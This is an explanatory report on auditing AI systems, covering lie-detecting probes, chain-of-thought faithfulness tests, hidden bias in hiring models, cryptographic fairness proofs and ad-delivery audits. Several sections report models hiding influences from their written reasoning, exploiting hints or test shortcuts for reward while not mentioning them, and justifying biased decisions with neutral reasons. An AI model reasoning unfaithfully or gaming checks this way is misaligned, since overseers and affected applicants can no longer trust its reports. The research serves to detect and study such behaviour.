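An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The pattern varied between models. Probes given the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where extra data could also make up for missing layers. A rule that requires the right amount of access for one model may require too much or too little for another.

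All of these scores are for the type of lie in the training examples. On new types, such as claiming not to know the answer when a user states a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Anyone considering a lie detector should therefore ask which types of lie it was tested on. In one new setting, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which other lies don't contain.

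### What small classifiers leave open

The fairness and substitution results come from classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters. A commercial hiring tool may run whole résumés through several models and filters, and a recruiter may make the final decision. The experiment can't show whether access to hidden layers would help an auditor find unfair treatment in a system like that.

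The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar models whose true gaps or swapped answers they already knew. A real auditor usually faces one system and has no such training set. The charts that compare combinations of resources are optimistic too, because they show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data.

The finding that queries matter more than access for measuring a fairness gap will probably hold for larger systems, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. There is much less reason to expect that access, data and computing power will substitute for one another at the same rates.

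### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues on several grounds that auditors need deeper access. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. The auditor also can't tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter placed around it. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it. The paper also calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

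Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and emphasise that it is practical. The same test works on any type of model, and the auditor doesn't have to redesign it when the developer changes the training process. Black-box access also exposes fewer trade secrets. They accept that it is not always enough, and would add intermediate access or outside information where the question requires it. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. The two papers therefore differ mainly on how much access an auditor should ask for by default.

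Goyal and colleagues' results support Casper and colleagues most clearly on manipulation, where an auditor who sees only decisions can do no better than chance. On lies, the results support a demand for less access, since one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit. For lies told under pressure, access to hidden layers slightly lowered the scores. An auditor who only wants to estimate a fairness gap would do better to negotiate for more queries.

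While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues studied internal values, not source code, but their substitution task shows how badly input/output auditing can fail when the developer is dishonest.

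Goyal and colleagues also tested only part of what Casper and colleagues ask for. Their probes could only read internal values. White-box auditors can also use a model's internals to search for inputs that make it fail, or train it a little further to bring out harmful abilities that ordinary queries don't reveal. The experiment didn't measure the value of those techniques, or of access to documents and training data.

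Deeper access can also help explain a gap that black-box tests have found. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex. With bare test prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept the differences small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company culture description from Meta's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with Black applicants ahead of white applicants and women ahead of men. Finding these differences required more realistic queries but no access to the models' internals.

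Karvonen and Marks used the model's internals to help identify the cause of the bias. Bias also appeared when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. A black-box auditor can't easily tell whether a model is responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of examples to find the direction in the model's internal values that distinguished Black from white people, then set every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. The college effect shrank significantly, which suggests that race accounted for much of it. Across their tests, this kind of edit brought racial and gender bias below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with a small loss of general ability in some models.

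An auditor with white-box access may also find biases that don't appear in a model's output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's race and gender affected models' internal representation of the user's expertise, but not the feature of the answers that the researchers measured. Socioeconomic status affected both. A white-box auditor could report the race effect as a hidden bias that a black-box auditor would miss. Whether it matters depends on whether some other prompt would make it affect the answers, as the realistic details did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

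### Testing whether an explanation is true

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor or a rejected applicant could read this reasoning, but it makes the decision more transparent only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually influenced the answer.

Researchers can test this by interfering with the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend much on those steps. They can also plant a hint, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

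1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Because the researcher planted the hint, it almost certainly caused most of the switches, though a few may have happened for other reasons.

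Chen and colleagues ran this test on two leading reasoning models in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied training that led models to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's own rates are higher. They averaged 69.7% over 10,276 switched answers and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

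The higher average is weak evidence that reasoning has become more truthful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could all have contributed to the difference.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how it is defined. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges. For the professor hint, the main method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor in passing and then credits the answer to something else can pass a phrase search, but it still misleads the reader. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret unless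 the auditor also reports how the judges decided.

Even when a model's reasoning faithfully discloses the hint, an applicant who receives only the final answer may not learn about it. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Internal access may help here too. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes of a model's internals predicted whether it would use a hint. It also reports that probes applied after the model had finished reasoning did better than a language model that read all of the reasoning. But given Goyal and colleagues' results on new types of lie, a probe trained on planted hints might not recognise other influences.

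### Explanations of decisions about people

In a setting closer to hiring than multiple-choice questions, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influenced decisions about job applicants, borrowers and students but weren't mentioned in the reasoning. Their method is an automated correspondence test. A language model reads a few applications, suggests factors that might sway the decision, and writes pairs of applications that differ only in one factor. The method reports a hidden bias if the decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain and the reasoning mentions the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

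Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on known biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and either to conceal this or to say so in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 concealed biases and correctly excluded all 40 disclosed ones.

They then tested seven models without planting anything. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by three to five percentage points, without citing sex or race as a reason. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other, though either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

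The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. For a third of the biases the method detected, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended factor, and all the hiring tests were for a software engineering job. The method can also find only factors that a language model suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat each result as a lead for further auditing, not a finding of discrimination. The hiring results do point in the same direction as those of Karvonen and Marks, who used hand-made tests on the same résumés and also found neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

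A model can do well on this test by disclosing its biases, so an auditor still has to judge separately whether its decisions are fair. Arcuschin and colleagues' method flagged 30 factors as hidden biases in the other six models, but it did not flag 27 of these in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. For 17 of the 27, the effect on Grok's decisions was not statistically significant. For the other 10, Grok's reasoning mentioned the factor, so the bias was not hidden. In university admissions, for example, its reasoning sometimes included the argument that an applicant would add diversity.

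Searching a model's reasoning for prejudiced remarks is also a poor substitute for testing its decisions. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025). In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was below 0.6. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in output bias.

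Some researchers are more optimistic about written reasoning. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can reveal unsafe behaviour even when it leaves out some influences. Arcuschin and colleagues mention a related argument that on sufficiently hard tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so they must contain much of the reasoning that produces it. This argument is more reassuring for a long research task than for a yes-or-no decision on one résumé, which a model can make without writing anything down. Even a model that needs the written steps can omit the applicant's name from the reasons it gives.

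### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google examined a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, and looked for signs that the model was taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

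Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking.

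In a similar run that Google did without that pressure, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A hiring firm could cause the same problem. If its tool's remarks about applicants' sex look bad in an audit, the firm has a reason to train the tool to stop making them. The tool may then stop mentioning sex while still favouring one sex over the other. An auditor would have to run a correspondence test to find out.

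## Cryptographic proofs and secure computation

Cryptography offers two ways to address companies' objection that giving auditors deeper access would expose trade secrets and personal data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about a hidden model is true without revealing anything else about the model. Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint figure, such as a selection rate, without showing one another their records.

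### How a zero-knowledge fairness proof works

Suppose the hiring firm wants to prove that its tool meets the four-fifths rule, but wants to keep both the model and the test applications secret. It would go through these steps:

1. The firm computes a short string of characters from the model's weights and a secret random number, and publishes the string. This is the commitment, and it serves as a fingerprint of the model.
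2. The firm commits to the test applications in the same way, or the auditor supplies them.
3. The firm runs the model on the applications and counts how many men and women advance.
4. The firm generates a proof that the model behind the first commitment, run on these applications, produces counts that meet the rule.
5. The auditor runs a checking program on the proof and the commitments, and the program accepts or rejects.

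According to *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a commitment to a model must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the model's weights from it, and binding, so that the firm can't later find a different model that fits the same commitment.

The firm has to translate every calculation into whole-number arithmetic without ordinary division. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the test "40/100 is at least four-fifths of 50/100" becomes "5 × 40 × 100 is at least 4 × 50 × 100". Both sides equal 20,000, so the tool just passes. The firm also has to translate the model's calculations this way, which is one reason proving a result takes far longer than computing it.

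*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a common type of proof that encodes the calculation as a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer. A false step changes the polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose an error. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial would pass this check less than once in 10³¹ attempts. The firm adds random values so that the check reveals nothing about the weights.

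### Proofs about decisions, groups and training

FairProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, gives each customer a certificate with their decision. The certificate states a distance and proves that anyone whose unprotected characteristics lie within that distance of the customer's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or other protected characteristics. A large distance is reassuring, but a small one is hard to interpret, because an applicant just above the cut-off would get a small distance even from a tool that ignored sex.

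The networks in the experiments were tiny, with at most ten neurons in two hidden layers. On German credit records, generating a proof took 1.17 minutes on average. The method divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple formula, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models. They also assume that the network's architecture is public, that there is an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and that the owner committed to the model before using it.

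*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead lets a developer prove that a model's demographic parity gap is below a public threshold, both on test data and on real decisions. The developer first commits to the model and proves the gap on test data. For a simple statistical model, this took about 10 seconds with 2,000 records and 157 seconds with 45,000. While the model is in use, each client sends the auditor a fingerprint of the query and the answer, which adds about a quarter of a second. Later, the developer proves the gap over all the recorded decisions. The auditor picks a random sample of these decisions, and the developer must prove that the committed model produced each one and that each matches the client's fingerprint.

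A sample is enough because a developer has to falsify many records to change the gap much. To shift it by ε, the developer must alter at least a fraction ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν decisions from each group, the chance of missing every altered record is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 checks per group, a developer who hides one percentage point of the gap goes undetected less than once in 100 million audits, and one who hides a quarter of a point goes undetected at most about once in 116. The auditor needs the same number of checks whether the tool has made ten thousand decisions or ten million.

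For the simple model, this final audit took about 83 minutes. Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters, but that figure averages the time over all decisions, including those the auditor never checks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, put the total at 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

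OATH also assumes that developer, auditor and clients do not collude, and that clients send truthful data. These are strong assumptions in hiring, where the client is likely to be the employer, who may want the tool to pass as much as its developer does. The method for narrowing the gap sets a separate cut-off for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

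ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, and can then prove the answer to any question an auditor can write as a program. The tests used a small film recommender and image classifiers with up to about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

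A demographic disparity audit using ZkAudit cost $108 in computing, though it ran on about 1,000 photographs of flowers. An audit that trained a recommender twice to compare the results cost $8,456. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it.

### The largest models so far

Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and some summary statistics, such as how much average income differs between two groups. Because they don't run the model on individual cases, they could handle a model with 47 million parameters, with a proof that took 343 seconds. Each layer of a network can enlarge a difference in its inputs only by a limited factor, so the factors for all the layers together give a limit for the output. This limit applies to average scores, so a tool could satisfy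 it and still have a large gap in selection rates once the employer sets a cut-off.

Researchers have gone much further with language models, but their proofs show that a particular model produced an answer, not that the answer was fair. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete answers, and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

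| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation | 1,259 seconds | No |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | All of a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds per text, in batches | Yes |

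A token is a word or part of a word, so FlashProve's default may be enough for a screening tool that answers with one token, "yes" or "no", provided that the application is short enough and the model doesn't write out its reasoning first.

Cryptographic proofs for large language models have advanced quickly. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg's system could prove a 4,096-token request to a model of that size for 6.4 cents.

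At that price, an auditor could afford a fairness test. Proving the model's answers for the 3,120 or so cases needed to detect a five-point gap would cost about $200 and take just over three days on one graphics processor. But Sable would suit only a model whose weights are already public, because its proofs leak information. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

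These systems also produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, which can give different answers from the original. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. FlashProve's version picked a different token 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to users, and the auditor would have to test that version for fairness.

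Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but calculates them from measurements of separate operations on artificial data.

### Adding up results without pooling records

A developer can prove a fairness gap only if someone has data on which groups applicants belong to, and employers often lack this data. Secure multiparty computation can help when different organisations hold different pieces of the data, or when none of them wants to reveal its own figures.

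Suppose employers A, B and C use the same tool and want to know how many women it has advanced in total. Their counts are 12, 7 and 21. Each employer splits its count into three random numbers, called shares, that add up to the count when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. Employer A, for example, splits 12 into 35, 81 and 96, which add up to 212. It keeps 35 and sends one of the remaining shares to each of the other employers.

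| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 12 | 35 | 81 | 96 |
| B's count, 7 | 62 | 19 | 26 |
| C's count, 21 | 48 | 90 | 83 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 45 | 90 | 05 |

Each employer adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 140, so the total is 40. B has seen only one share of A's count, 81, and that share would be equally likely whatever the count was. If the employers do the same for women who applied, men who applied and men who advanced, they can calculate the tool's overall impact ratio.

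The method does not protect C if A and B work together, because they can subtract their own counts from the total. It also can't stop an employer from entering a false count.

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with InfoJobs, a Spanish job site, to design a version for hiring. The vendor sets up the monitoring, and the computation runs between the employer and a trusted third party, such as a research centre. Applicants voluntarily give the third party their protected characteristics after learning the outcome of their application.

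The third party turns each answer into a number, G, and picks a random number, R. It sends G + R to the employer and keeps −R. If 1 stands for a woman and R is 58, the employer gets 59 and the third party keeps −58. The third party then deletes the original answer, and applicants have to trust it to do so. People who decline to answer get a dummy value, so the employer cannot see who took part.

The employer knows who advanced but not who is a woman. The two computers therefore jointly test each pair of shares, without revealing the answer to either one, and add up the results for applicants who advanced. The process reveals only group figures, which can still expose someone who is the only member of a group.

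InfoJobs ran the system on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024, which took about 46 minutes. That is fast enough for regular monitoring, but the test does not show that the division of trust works, because InfoJobs simulated the third party internally. The test also used only age and gender, which some users had already provided. He and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol and do not collude.

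Protecting against participants who break the rules costs much more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image network this way could take 5 petabytes of communication, or about $450,000 in data charges. Multiparty computation is already used for simpler calculations. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, an example He and colleagues cite, uses it to compare pay by sex and race without seeing each employer's data.

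### From a valid proof to a fair tool

A firm could prove that one model is fair and then screen applicants with another. To prevent this, it could attach a proof to every decision, tied to the same commitment as the fairness proof. Proving 10,000 decisions with Sable would cost about $640 and take one graphics processor about 11 days. Each update to the model would also need a new commitment and a new fairness proof.

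Proving only a sample of the calculation takes less work but can miss false parts. Lim and Yong's method always proves the first and last parts, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, a single audit has a 1.9% chance of finding it, and it takes 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance. The random choice must also come from a source outside the provider's control, after the provider has committed to the calculation. Otherwise, a provider who could predict the sample could keep trying until it missed the false part.

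*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check, in which the provider reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. But the provider has to disclose some of the model's weights with each check.

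Another option is attested hardware, which runs the model in a protected part of a chip and signs a statement of what software ran there. An outsider can use the statement to confirm which model the auditor tested and which one is now making decisions. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) report in *ZK-SR117* that such hardware runs at nearly normal speed. However, it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and they point out that the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks have already broken the protection on some Intel chips. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends hardware where everyone is willing to trust the manufacturer, sampling for high volumes of decisions, and full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits.

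Neither a proof nor a chip can show whether a recruiter followed the model's recommendation. To check this, an auditor would have to compare the proven outputs with the employer's records of who got an interview.

The test data may also differ from real applicants' data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof on test data the developer already knew may not hold for fresh data, and recommends test data that are independent of the model and its training data. Franzese and colleagues warn that collecting their own data is slow and expensive for auditors, so OATH checks the gap again on real decisions.

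Uddin and colleagues ran their tests on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They split these into 32 batches and proved the demographic parity gap in under 4 seconds per batch. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in the data they had set aside for testing. They also found that the software had read a special code in the data as an actual value, which distorted the gap. A proof would have certified the wrong figure, so they published a rule for cleaning the data and committed to it in advance. They chose the sample using a fixed public string. To stop a bank from picking favourable cases, they propose using a random value that the bank can't predict, but they have not built this yet.

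Cryptography can't establish which measure of fairness to use. A tool could meet OATH's threshold for groups and still treat similar individuals differently. A developer can prove several measures, but each needs its own program and proof. Uddin and colleagues also proved how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, which took about 15 seconds per batch. An auditor who receives only the agreed results still can't search the model for problems that nobody anticipated.

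Finally, someone must be willing to pay for the proof. Most of the computing cost falls on the developer, and a developer with an unfair model can decline to produce one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare their $8,456 audit with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison shows that proofs are affordable, but not that developers would pay for them voluntarily, since listed companies buy financial audits because the law requires them.

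Uddin and colleagues have a stronger case for banks. Supervisors already demand evidence about banks' models, so a proof could replace some of the paperwork. According to He and colleagues, hiring companies could use the monitoring reports both to show compliance with the AI Act and to stand out from competitors. InfoJobs' demonstration took about five months of a data scientist's time, mostly for connecting data sources and designing the reports.

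## Tests of deployed systems by outsiders and by insiders

Developers rarely offer proofs of this kind, so most evidence about systems in use comes from researchers who test them from outside or persuade a company to share its records. Outsiders can run controlled experiments, but they see little of what happens to real applicants or patients. Researchers with access to a company's records can see those outcomes, but the company decides who gets access.

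### Correspondence tests of language models

Social scientists have sent employers matched fictitious applications for decades. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the method to language models. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They then went through these steps:

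1. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and other clues to race and sex from the résumés and interview transcripts.
2. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by adding a suitable name, title and pronouns.
3. They asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and sex, to check that the signals worked. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
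4. They asked eight models to rate every version from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings.

Impact ratios on the real applications were ambiguous. GPT-3.5 gave a 5 more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white ones, but white applicants did better when the cut-off was 4. Either pattern could reflect real differences in qualifications. The eight versions of an application have the same qualifications, so a consistent difference in their ratings must come from the signals of race and gender. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and when they moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

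A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass this test automatically, but it might treat groups the same as before. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 applications without names and pronouns, the impact ratios hardly changed. The remaining text contained enough clues to predict race and sex fairly accurately.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a larger test of 14 models. Each model gave yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. A similar test of 13 of the models compared men with women. The table shows which group each of six models favoured, and by how many percentage points.

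| Model | Released | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.1 | Men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | Women, 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.0 | Women, 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Black, 1.0 | Women, 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.6 | Women, 0.7 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants or men. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 108 large American firms favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 points. They suggest that developers reversed the bias through later training, which shapes how a model behaves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo.

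A model can respond to names even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini treated the two applicants differently in 1,775 pairs (about 7%), but the differences almost cancelled out because it favoured the Black name in 904 and the white name in 871. Some of these differences may be random variation in how the model runs, although the researchers chose settings meant to prevent it. Any difference that the name caused violates individual fairness.

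### From a simulated task to an employer's process

Neither study tested a commercial hiring product. An employer may ask the model a different question than these studies did, and the answer can favour a different group. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a recruiter and estimate salaries, and the model's estimates averaged $899 higher for men. All five models in that study gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%.

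Part of that salary gap came from wording. The men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor therefore has to check each output the employer uses and decide whether the test should measure the effect of gendered wording.

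Small changes to the instructions can also change the results. Karvonen and Marks produced racial gaps in three leading models by describing Meta as the employer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give their reasoning before answering, but came back when the models also had to be highly selective. The gaps were about as large without the diversity language in Meta's description, so that language was not the main cause.

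How a résumé is written can also change the decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests this by rewriting résumés without changing the candidate's competence, and reports that even the models best at identifying strong candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions. If one group tends to write in a style that the model rates lower, a test that only swaps names will miss the effect.

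An employer's cut-off can enlarge the effect of a small difference in scores. Suppose women's scores follow the same bell curve as men's but average a tenth of a standard deviation higher. If half of the men advance, 54% of the women do, and men's impact ratio is 0.93. If only 1% of the men advance, 1.3% of the women do, and the ratio drops to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. A recruiter may then overrule the tool or ignore it. To learn about a particular employer, an auditor would have to run the correspondence test on that employer's tool, with its instructions, postings and cut-off, and then follow what the recruiters do with the results.

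### Paired advertisements on Facebook

Outsiders can test a real system more directly if anyone can become a customer, as on an advertising platform. Job ads matter because people can't apply for a job they never hear about. An advertiser chooses the audience and budget, and the platform holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. The result depends on the bids and the platform's prediction of how relevant each ad is to that person.

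Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether the platform itself skews who sees them. They gave ads for different jobs the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

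Some of the skew in ad audiences comes from the market. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. This fits earlier work by Lambrecht and Tucker, cited in *Fairness Drift* (2026), which found that a gender-neutral job ad reached fewer women because advertising to women costs more.

Ali and colleagues ran Facebook ads with stereotypically male and female pictures that were more than 98% transparent, to isolate the platform's predictions from users' reactions. Users saw only a white square, so they couldn't have reacted to the pictures, but the ads still reached different audiences. Facebook's software was therefore probably classifying the images automatically.

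Facebook could still argue that more men are qualified for lumber work, and American law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this by advertising two delivery jobs that require similar qualifications, one at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly men, and one at Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers are mostly women. The ads ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, so both would be affected alike if more men were online that day or other advertisers were bidding more for women. A difference in who saw the two ads therefore points to the platform's own choices.

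Imana and colleagues found such a difference on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's system could still be unfair, since the test could have missed a small skew. Qualifications can't explain the skew on Facebook, but the test didn't measure how many women missed out on a job because of it.

An auditor can also test the delivery of education ads for racial skew by pairing ads for similar courses at schools that attract different racial groups. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) used this method, and a later study by some of the same researchers treats its results as evidence of bias. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so auditors have to infer it from location. For example, they can upload a list of Black voters from one area and white voters from another, then see where the ad appeared.

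### What Meta changed, and what later tests found

In June 2022, the federal government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. For housing ads, Meta also stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed not to offer targeting options based on protected characteristics.

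The largest change was a new Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an ad is running to bring its actual audience closer to the eligible one. The system measures variance, the share of impressions (showings of the ad) that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If men are 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta would have to keep variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%, under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

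*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the system. The researchers couldn't switch it off for housing ads, so they ran other ads twice, once labelled as housing and once not. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. By sex, variance without the system was below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less room for improvement.

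These figures are approximate because Meta doesn't disclose the target for each ad. Imana and colleagues estimated each target from the average audience of the ads that used the system, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were.

The system brought this improvement, but ads with it reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with a hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The researchers also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

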